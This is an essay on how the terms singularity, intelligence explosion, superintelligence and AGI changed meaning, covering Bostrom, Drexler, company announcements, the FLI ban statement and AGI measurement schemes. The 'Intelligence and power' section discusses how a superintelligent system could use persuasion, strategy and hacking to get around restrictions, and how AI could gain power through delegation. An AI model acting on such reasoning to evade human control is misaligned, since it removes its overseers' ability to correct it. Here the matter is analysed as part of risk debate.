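Muehlhauser replaced "singularity" with "intelligence explosion" in the title of one of his own works. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a biography from his time at the Singularity Institute, credits him with a *Singularity FAQ* and *Facing the Singularity*, an introduction to the subject that he published online in chapters. He later collected the chapters in an ebook, which MIRI (2013) announced on 13 April as *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. One reader objected that the new phrase had no emotional appeal.

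The change of term also created a logical problem. The introduction had stated that machines would surpass human intelligence this century and that "this event", the singularity, would be the most important in Earth's history. In Muehlhauser's (2013) description in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, "this event" is the intelligence explosion. "Singularity" could name the surpassing of human intelligence, but "intelligence explosion" doesn't quite fit, because it refers to the feedback that might carry machines past that threshold or far beyond it. If human engineers built a smarter-than-human machine that never improved itself, machines would have surpassed human intelligence without an intelligence explosion.

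Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, raised this difficulty on Twitter some years later. He didn't understand why people discussing the future used "singularity" less, since many of them still thought an intelligence explosion likely, "even if it's 'slow'". One reply defined an intelligence explosion as a discontinuous jump in capability that comes from recursive self-improvement. By that definition, an intelligence explosion can't be slow. But Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies "recursive self-improvement" even to situations in which humans still do almost all the work, so the replacement is now used somewhat loosely too.

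Ladish accepted the distinctions but said that "intelligence explosion" sounds like a process, while he wanted a word for the outcome. He seems to have meant the changed world that follows, whatever happens to humanity in it. Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, answered that he still used "singularity" for the event and "post-singularity" for the time after it. He traced the word to Vinge's observation that the arrival of superintelligence makes it hard to foresee what comes next. Soares thus kept the claim of unpredictability, which "intelligence explosion" leaves out, even though his institute had sold the name.

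## Superintelligence: from Bostrom's book to a company goal

People also needed a word for what an "intelligence explosion" might produce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had been writing about "superintelligence" since the 1990s, and his 2014 book of that name made it the usual word among risk researchers. Ten years later, companies were using it for what they meant to build.

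### A definition and a date

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all fields, including science, wisdom and social skills. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. In his *FAQ* (1998) on the subject, Bostrom also allowed for a human brain with extra circuitry, so a person who merged with a machine could qualify, though the definition didn't require a merger.

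Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence because they aren't intellects and a single person does better than they do in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

To answer the question in his title, Bostrom compared computers with brains, much as Kurzweil would in 2005:

1. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each. If every synapse carries 100 signals a second and every signal contains 5 bits, the brain performs roughly 10^17 operations per second.
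2. The roboticist Hans Moravec had arrived at a much lower figure, 10^14, by estimating what a computer would need to do the work of the retina and scaling up.
3. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12. Supercomputers therefore needed about six doublings to reach Moravec's figure and sixteen to reach 10^17.
4. At one doubling every 12 to 18 months, they would get to 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and to 10^17 between 2015 and 2024.

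For the software, he guessed that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to understand the brain's basic principles well enough for engineers to copy them.

IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure in 2005, and Bostrom noted in a postscript that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years. This didn't refute him, because the higher figure might have been right, but a hardware estimate settles little when its two ends differ by a factor of a thousand. In his abstract, Bostrom had promised "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. In 2008 he explained that he had chosen "case" deliberately, since one could also make a case against, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent.

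Bostrom also argued that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI. AIs would help build better AIs, as in Good's loop, and funding would increase because each improvement would be worth so much. One AI could also pass its skills to others by copying, which people can't do.

A further argument does not depend on a loop. If chips kept doubling in speed every 18 months, the same AI would think twice as fast after each doubling. After a few doublings it would be a "weak superintelligence", a mind with human abilities that runs much faster. Ten doublings would take fifteen years and make it about a thousand times as fast. But it is unclear whether such a mind would meet Bostrom's own definition. A mediocre mathematician with a thousand times as long to think may still not be smarter than the best mathematicians. Vinge had made a similar point with his example of the dog.

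### Why Bostrom gave up "singularity"

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) complained that people had used "singularity" "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had picked up an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he dropped the word for clarity. But clarity doesn't fully explain the decision, because he could have stated which sense he meant, as philosophers often do. Connotations are harder to remove, because readers still associate them with a word after it has been defined.

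Bostrom kept one idea from the singularity literature, the intelligence explosion, and "particularly the prospect of machine superintelligence". He described how economic growth sped up after the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and he accepted that some readers would expect another such jump. But he did not rest his case on growth curves, because he thought there were stronger reasons to take machine intelligence seriously. Someone who distrusts every extrapolation in Kurzweil can therefore still follow Bostrom's argument.

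Bostrom had also become wary of predicting dates. He observed that forecasters of radical change like to say "twenty years" because this is near enough to get attention but far enough away to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. He added that twenty years may also be about the time left in a forecaster's career. In the surveys he reported, the median expert gave a 90 percent chance that machines able to do most human jobs would exist by 2075. He thought this was too confident, and that even 2100 might be too early for a 90 percent chance.

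### What the definition requires

In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, Fitch quotes the book's definition of a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human "cognitive performance" in "virtually all domains of interest". Almost every part of this definition needs some interpretation.

The word "intellect" suggests a single mind. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies from his definition of superintelligence partly because he did not count them as intellects, but by 2014 he used the word more loosely, as his account of collective superintelligence shows.

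"Greatly exceeds" rules out a machine that is only slightly better than people. Applying the phrase requires a way to measure performance in each domain, and general wisdom has nothing comparable to chess ratings. Some domains also limit how well anyone can perform. A competent adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can greatly exceed one at that game.

The comparison with "humans" is vaguer than the earlier one with "the best human brains". It could mean a typical person, the best specialists, or all specialists working together, and a machine might greatly exceed one of these without matching the next. Good's definition compared the machine with any single person, so it also left open how the machine would compare with people working together.

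"Virtually all domains of interest" excludes chess computers, however good they are. In 2014 Bostrom listed programs that were already superhuman at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but he didn't regard any of them as a superintelligence. His "virtually all" is slightly weaker than Good's "all" because it allows exceptions such as noughts and crosses. Both standards are still much higher than an intelligence explosion requires.

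Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with its own encyclopedia of such terms, defines as follows:

- A speed superintelligence, in EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence, in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains.
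- A quality superintelligence, in EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

The collective form reverses part of the 1998 exclusion. Today's companies still don't qualify, because a collective superintelligence would have to outperform current systems, including them. But a future organisation could qualify, even if none of its members were superhuman.

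*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares the three forms by what they are good at. A person who thought ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one would. A collective does best when people can divide the work into independent parts, and it loses time to communication. Quality is the hardest to measure, since it isn't obvious what ten times the quality would mean. Bostrom thought each form could eventually build the others, so that in the long run they could all do the same things.

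Readers of the notes disagreed about how much a collective gains by adding members. Phil Goetz estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He blamed organisation, because no scientist can keep up with most of what the others find. A commenter who had done experiments on graphene replied that the easy discoveries had run out. The first graphene experiments were simple, and each later one was harder. The commenter added that if organisation were the whole problem, science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without slowing down, and found that very dubious.

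Bad organisation would hold back only the collective form of superintelligence that Bostrom describes. A shortage of easy discoveries would also slow down a fast mind or a brilliant one, so it would lower the returns from an intelligence explosion.

### What is left of the five claims

In Bostrom's definition the threshold is the whole subject. The other claims become things to argue about once the word is in place.

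Like Good's ultraintelligent machine, a superintelligence could design better machines. But the definition leaves the rest of the feedback claim open, and engineers might build the first superintelligence through many decades of ordinary research. The definition also doesn't settle how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI, and the experts in Bostrom's survey disagreed widely about this. The leading AI researchers gave a 5 percent chance that it would arrive within two years of human-level machines and a 50 percent chance that it would arrive within thirty. The figures for all groups combined were 10 and 75 percent. Bostrom thought a quick transition was more likely than the respondents did. They could all use the word "superintelligence" without accepting a particular view of how fast the transition would be, which was much harder with "singularity".

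Unlike "singularity", "superintelligence" does not imply acceleration. If a government built a superintelligence and used it only to prove theorems, the economy might hardly change. Unpredictability is at most a consequence of superintelligence, and only a partial one if Yudkowsky was right about Deep Blue.

The definition also leaves the outcome open. Bostrom thought an extremely good or extremely bad outcome was somewhat more likely than one in between, and he used the rest of the book to explain why. Unlike Kurzweil's singularity, the definition doesn't include a merger of humans and machines, abundance or the date 2045, though a person could still believe in any of them.

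### One scale and one mind

Bostrom compared progress in AI to a train that might not stop, or even slow down, at "Humanville Station". The image only works if every system, from a mouse to a superintelligence, has a position on a single track. His own evidence doesn't fit this well. In 2014, programs beat everyone at chess, equalled the best at bridge and played Go like very strong amateurs. Bostrom also quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who was struck that AI had mastered most things that need thinking but little of what people and animals do without thinking.

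The definition, unlike the train metaphor, doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Suppose we score a machine and a human in a hundred domains. If the machine scores far higher in 98 of them, we can call it a superintelligence without deciding how much chess is worth compared with poetry. We need such weights only when the results are more mixed. Until somebody chooses them, we can't use the definition to rank machines that fall short of superintelligence, and "close to superintelligence" has no clear meaning.

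In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, raised a different problem with treating intelligence as one quantity. He argued that the usual definitions don't distinguish learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. People normally have both abilities, though an expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate the two when they train a system, freeze it and release it. Drexler thought the distinction mattered for safety, because someone who assumes that a highly competent machine must also be learning will expect it to keep changing, and will overlook the option of testing a fixed version and using only that.

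Drexler also objected to thinking of advanced AI as a mind. Bostrom had warned readers not to imagine AI as human-like, because human minds are a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. Drexler replied that minds of any kind are a tiny cluster in the space of possible intelligent systems. Even the abstract "rational agent" of decision theory, which chooses the actions that best serve its goals, fills what he called a "mind-shaped slot".

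As an alternative, Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services". A translation system could use superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would only translate a text and then stop. Other services could design aircraft, write software or criticise each other's plans. Some would develop new services, so together they could take on any new task, which is what Drexler means by general intelligence. The services could also speed up their own development, because AI research consists of many separate jobs, such as designing chips and comparing training methods, which people can automate one at a time without building a machine that rewrites itself.

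Drexler therefore kept the threshold and the feedback, and he expected rapid progress. He continued to use "superintelligent-level" as an adjective, but he rejected the noun, which suggests a single agent with its own plans.

Drexler argued against treating a pool of services as one big agent, because there is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into one goal and because some services would have opposing jobs. A client can also ask one service for advice and then consult its competitor, which makes no sense if they are a single entity.

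Drexler's objection only partly succeeds against Bostrom's definition, because a pool of services that vastly outperformed every existing institution would count as a collective superintelligence. But Drexler is right that most of the debate about risk had concerned a single agent, and the phrase "a superintelligence" makes people more likely to picture one.

The best reply to Drexler is that people will build such agents anyway, because a system that can run a project for a month is more useful than one that answers a question and stops. Drexler conceded that people would want systems that plan and act, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge by accident. He denied only that machines with an open-ended ability to transform themselves would be much more useful than the services.

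Developments since 2019 support only some of his views. He thought that largely distinct systems would, or easily could, handle translation, theorem proving and aircraft design. But a single language model now translates, proves theorems and writes code, and developers can turn it into an agent by giving it tools and a goal. His distinction between learning and competence has held up better, because companies still mostly release models whose internal settings no longer change.

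### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) propose an alternative to seeing AI as a potential superintelligence. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main disagreement with the superintelligence view concerns a chain of three steps: AI becomes more capable, it becomes more powerful, and people lose control of it. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who hold that view treat the first two steps as practically the same, so they concentrate on how to control a powerful machine. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that capability brings power. A machine might plan brilliantly and still have no bank account, no right to sign contracts and no access to the electricity grid.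 For safety, they look to institutions, incentives and regulation.

Bostrom's definition mentions only cognitive performance, so it does not contain this confusion. A system that met the definition would still be a superintelligence if nobody ever connected it to anything. The mistake, if it is one, is in inferring from the definition that a superintelligence would be dangerous.

There is a good argument for that step, however. Persuasion, strategy and computer hacking are domains of interest, and Bostrom listed social skills in 1998. People use these skills to gain power and get around rules. A machine that greatly exceeded us in virtually everything would also greatly exceed us in these, so restrictions that hold a clever human might not hold it. Vinge had the same worry when he dismissed the idea of confining a superhuman mind.

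But restrictions needn't depend on human guards alone. In a chapter titled "Supercapabilities do not entail 'superpowers'", Drexler argued that a world with strong AI-based security could withstand a superintelligent agent that came later. The disagreement then depends largely on how fast AI improves, which Bostrom's definition leaves out. The defenders will probably have systems nearly as good as the one they are guarding against if AI improves over decades, but they may not if one project gets far ahead within weeks.

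Other critics doubt that "normal" is the right word. The reply *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is normal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives handing most of a company's big decisions to AI. AI would then gain power without escaping or deceiving anyone, because managers would hand it over. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a company can take its decisions back, but it is doubtful that it would if its competitors kept theirs automated and made more money.

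### What the companies mean by it

Bostrom wrote about superintelligence as something humanity should prepare for. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their announcement described a safe superintelligence as the company's one goal and one product. It was only a few paragraphs long, and they didn't define "superintelligence" in it.

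Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, didn't define it either. In *Reflections*, a blog post from January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". He expected superintelligent tools to speed up scientific discovery enormously and so increase abundance and prosperity. This brought back the ideas of acceleration and plenty, now attached to a word Bostrom had chosen partly to avoid techno-utopian associations. The word "tools" also fits poorly with Bostrom's "intellect", and Vinge would have rejected it.

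Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025. In a public letter that July, *Personal Superintelligence*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly so far, and that superintelligence was now in sight. He said others in the industry wanted to use it centrally to automate all valuable work, while Meta would give everyone their own superintelligence to help them pursue their goals, make things and be better friends.

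Zuckerberg's version includes feedback but is hard to combine with a demanding threshold. It is unclear in what sense an owner would be directing an assistant that greatly exceeded them in virtually every domain, including judgement and persuasion. Good had at least mentioned docility as a condition, whereas the word "personal" makes it sound like a feature of the product.

Microsoft moved furthest from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a team to work on "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very advanced AI that always serves people. He wanted systems that solve particular problems, tend to specialise in one domain and have limited autonomy, and medicine was one of his main examples. Bostrom's definition excludes a machine that outperforms every doctor at diagnosis but does nothing else, just as it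 excludes a chess computer. Such a machine would fit well among Drexler's services. Suleyman's approach may well be safer because it favours these narrower systems.

The adjectives "safe", "personal" and "humanist" all describe a good outcome. Companies can reasonably name what they hope to achieve, as people did with "Friendly AI", but a product name can easily give the impression that somebody has settled whether a superintelligence can be kept under control, which Bostrom treated as an open question.

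### Something to prohibit

Campaigners needed a stricter meaning of "superintelligence" because they wanted to stop people from building it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as people with little else in common, such as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

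A short preamble describes the companies' goal as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. "All humans" means that beating the average person isn't enough, but it could refer to each person separately or everyone together. The preamble also distinguishes superintelligence from innovative AI tools, which it presents favorably. Suleyman's medical system would presumably count as a tool, so Microsoft could build much of what it calls superintelligence without breaking the prohibition.

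The high threshold makes the Statement easier to sign but harder to enforce. By the time a system outperforms all humans at essentially everything, a company has already developed it, so a regulator would need an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of computing power used in training or the share of AI research that machines can do. The share of research would be especially important if Good was right about feedback. A system that was superb at AI research and poor at everything else wouldn't meet the definition, but it might soon design one that did. Supporters could reply that building a superintelligence with the help of another AI is still building one, but then the prohibition would have to cover research that looks ordinary at first.

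The Statement also depends on readers taking "superintelligence" in roughly Bostrom's sense. The US government adopted a broader sense in September 2026 that also covers ordinary AI, and in that sense the same sentence would call for a ban on developing ordinary AI such as spam filters.

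## Artificial general intelligence: a research label that became a milestone

Before Altman wrote about superintelligence, OpenAI's stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers first used the term to describe the kind of AI they wanted to work on. It later became a milestone that a company might announce it had reached, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft came to depend on such an announcement.

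### A better title than "Real AI"

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes his definition, which covers systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a human mind.

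The phrase spread among AI researchers by another route. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it because he thought "intelligence" was vague and no real intelligence would ever be totally general, but he liked the other suggestions less.

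The word "general" set AGI apart from the AI of the time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gives as examples programs that recognised zip codes, detected credit card fraud or filtered spam, each of which could do only one thing. People could use the label for a research aim without agreeing how general a system had to be to count as AGI, and in 2002 no system was close enough for them to have to decide.

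Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Morris and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks and which people. In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter offered a more precise definition, quoted by the writer Benjamin Todd in *Do we already have AGI?*: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition doesn't mention humans, and it describes an ability that systems can have to different degrees.

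### A clause in a contract

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sets a high threshold, because the systems must outperform people with little supervision. Morris and colleagues like that the definition ignores how the machine works and suggests something to measure. But some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear economic value. The definition also seems to include physical work such as nursing and building, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since it closed its robotics division in 2021.

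The target could also change. If machines translate documents for almost nothing, people will pay much less for translation, and translation will make up a smaller share of economically valuable work. A company could keep automating jobs and find that most of the remaining value was in the work its systems still did badly.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft made the definition of AGI a commercial matter. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites a December 2024 TechCrunch report that the two companies had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone generate billions too. The test also depends on the market. If two companies owned identical models, but one had a monopoly and the other faced ten competitors, only the first might earn enough profit for its model to count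 as AGI.

Before he ran Microsoft's AI division, Mustafa Suleyman proposed a smaller financial test, in which an AI gets $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. This test at least measures what one system can do, although Morris and colleagues worry about giving a machine no goal except profit.

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* explains that Microsoft originally had the first right to use OpenAI's technology in its products until OpenAI declared AGI. That gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to object. On 28 October 2025, the companies agreed to new terms that weakened both incentives. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and Microsoft would have rights to "post-AGI" models through 2032. The panel would still need to know what counts as AGI.

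### Measuring it by levels

Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI* with other researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper compares nine earlier definitions and draws six principles from them, three of which exclude much of what other people had required. Whether a system counts as AGI should depend on what it can do, so it needn't resemble a brain or be conscious. It should have to handle cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. And it should count if it is capable of these tasks, even if nobody has deployed it. This last principle rules out the profit test, since a model earns nothing until it is on sale.

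Their other main idea was to replace the single threshold with a scale. Morris and colleagues grade performance and generality separately:

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
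| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so it can be much better at a few. The language models of September 2023 wrote short essays competently but were still "emerging" at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they were Emerging AGI overall. Rival definitions also fit on the scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, which fits level 1. Legg's own definition fits level 2, and OpenAI's Charter fits level 4.

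Level 2, or Competent AGI, is harder to reach than it sounds because the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. An AI's writing, for example, is compared only with that of fluent writers. A Competent AGI would therefore draft contracts, design molecules and translate Korean about as well as the median lawyer, chemist and translator. The scheme's "human level" means median skill across a far wider range of tasks than any one person can do.

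Morris and colleagues didn't propose a benchmark. They left open which tasks it should include, whether some should be compulsory and what share a system must pass, though they thought the share would probably be very high but below 100 percent. They also wrote that finding tasks that people can typically do but a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. This is hard to reconcile with a standard of "most" tasks, which a system could meet while failing a few.

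The scheme also has five grades for performance but only two for breadth, "narrow" and "general". This is odd, since "general" was the word that set AGI apart in the first place. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's objection to this two-way split. They propose five levels of generality instead.

### Measuring it by abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and deep as those of a single well-educated adult. They explicitly reject a superhuman combination of everybody's skills as the standard.

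They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over decades by analysing which scores on mental tests tend to rise and fall together. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten areas, gave each 10 percent of the total and graded two models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
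|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The tasks are often easy for people. To test long-term memory storage, one might ask a model to recall an address from earlier in the day or summarise the ending of a novel draft it read yesterday. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, though it got full marks for calculus. Both models also scored zero on the part of the memory retrieval test that checks whether they invent facts.

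Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. The choice matters little for GPT-5. If any one ability counted double, GPT-5's total would be between about 52 percent (for memory storage) and 61 percent (for mathematics or reading and writing). Adding the scores at all is more questionable. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its performance. On that comparison, the lowest score should matter most, and it is zero for both models. They warn that a system that scored 90 percent overall but had no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

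The weights affect a system's measured progress towards AGI but not what counts as AGI, because a system reaches 100 percent only with full marks in everything. However, people have to grade the tasks by judgement, and two graders might disagree.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, counts it as a strength that this definition fixes the list of abilities in advance, because a company can't then drop the ones its model fails without declaring a revision. But the definition doesn't make clear whether a system only has to perform well when prompted. A machine that answered every question correctly but never managed a project by itself could reach 100 percent without being "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's sense.

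*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google researchers, also draws on human cognition. It builds on the levels with a taxonomy of the mental abilities that an AGI should be able to match, because the term "AGI" still lacked empirical grounding.

### GPT-6 Astra on both scales

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and declared that the AGI era had arrived. Its main evidence was ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9 percent with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

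On its launch page, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His claim applies only to the benchmark. ARC Prize said it was not claiming AGI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6* (2026) quotes the reply by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, who complained that Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus listed ten requirements for AGI and thought Astra met only one or two. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Since he allows for any of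 three models, AGI in his sense is hardly a milestone, but it might be a period, like Kurzweil's singularity.

Both measurement schemes are more useful than this exchange. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC tests under reasoning about new problems, where GPT-5 already scored 7 out of 10, so even a perfect result would add only 3 points to its total of 57. Astra may well have improved in other areas too, but it still has trouble storing long-term memories. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes how Astra learned during the games and wrote its own software tools, but says that "the learning dies with the run". If Astra therefore gets no points for storage, its total can't exceed 90 percent, and it is not an AGI on this definition.

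The answer might be different under the levels. Level 2 requires competence at only "most" tasks, so a model that forgot everything between sessions could still be a Competent AGI. Astra's results are also evidence that it can learn new skills, which is emphasised in the scheme, though an assessor might reply that a skill hardly counts as learned if it disappears after each session. Todd wrote before Astra's release that even the 2025 update of *Levels of AGI* rated AI only as "emerging". He listed tasks that AI failed at, such as projects lasting more than a couple of days and dealing with people who are trying to cheat the system. Assessors would have to test Astra on such tasks, against skilled adults, before rating it Competent.

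Each scheme is stricter in some respects. Hendrycks and colleagues give more weight to Astra's poor memory, but a machine with a perfect score under their scheme might know no more law or chemistry than a well-educated adult. It could then fall short of level 2 of the other scheme, which compares it with lawyers and chemists.

Forrester, a technology consultancy, decided that Astra was AGI by its August 2025 criteria, which require software that learns, collaborates and builds tools. It accused Marcus of shifting his standard for AGI towards superintelligence, since he had helped to write *A Definition of AGI* but now relied on other requirements. The accusation has some merit, because in 2022 he had asked for success at only three of five tasks, one of which was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. But Astra probably fails the definition in the 2025 paper as well, so Marcus's conclusion doesn't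 depend on his harder test. Forrester's first stage of AGI covers a system that acts "within a specific domain under close supervision", which sounds a lot like the narrow AI that the term AGI was meant to exclude.

### What AGI keeps of the singularity

AGI also refers to a threshold, but usually a lower one, at about human level. The exact level depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues require a machine to match one educated adult, while OpenAI requires it to outperform people at most work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one definition under which an AGI performs all cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which would make it a superintelligence.

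The meaning of AGI no longer includes the ability to design better machines. Good's ultraintelligent machine could do this because it surpassed people at all intellectual activities. An AGI that can do most of those activities might not be able to do AI research, which a well-educated adult usually can't do either. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out AI research and development without human input. They also list superintelligence and "Replacement AI", which would make human labour obsolete, and say that such systems can arrive before or after AGI.

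Someone who thinks AGI would lead to an intelligence explosion therefore has to argue for it, as Todd does. He thinks a machine that could do almost everything people do could also do AI research, which might compress a century of scientific progress into ten years. That inference is reasonable for a system much broader than the definition requires, but weaker for one that barely meets it.

The definitions also leave out acceleration. Morris and colleagues expect that a Competent AGI (level 2) may bring rapid social change, but that isn't part of the standard for reaching the level. The term also doesn't imply that the future is unpredictable or that the outcome will be good. OpenAI's mission is to make sure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which would be unnecessary if AGI were beneficial by definition.

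### What critics think it adds

The most obvious addition is the comparison with human ability. A reader of Todd's essay objected that human ability varies enormously with time and tools. A mathematician is much better with a pencil than without one, and better still with software. Morris and colleagues left open whether the people in a comparison should have tools, including AI ones. If they should, the standard will rise whenever the tools improve.

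*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) uses the levels as an example of a definition that starts with seemingly neutral aims, such as a common language for comparing models. The scheme does need value judgements, since one of its principles is that testers should choose tasks people value, and people value different tasks. But a test that reflects somebody's priorities can still be useful, as school exams are, provided its designers say what they chose and why.

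Critics also object to the idea of a single crossing point, because AI's abilities are "jagged". GPT-5, for example, had full marks in mathematics and none in storing memories. Years could therefore pass between the day a system satisfies the first definition of AGI and the day it satisfies the last. Toner argues that the differences between definitions would have mattered little if AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a human, because a system would then have met them all at about the same time. Todd agrees that the scale is continuous and the line arbitrary, but defends drawing it at the human level. He argues that AI below that level remains a tool that makes people more productive, while a machine that can do almost everything people do is more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species.

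Todd's argument is a reason to watch for human-level AI, but the consequences need not begin at that level. He expects that AI might automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, which would start the feedback earlier. A machine could also match a well-educated adult and change little if it cost more than employing the adult.

A more political criticism is that AGI comes with the aims of the futurists who wanted it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argued in 2024 that techno-optimism and the transhumanism it supports owe less to science than to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. Fisher and Severini themselves are more cautious. They find that some thinkers gave up the singularity's language because it sounded mystical, but may have kept its assumptions, such as the belief that technological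 progress will continue in the same direction. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, treats AGI, superintelligence and the singularity as a single body of speculation, full of vague and unfounded claims.

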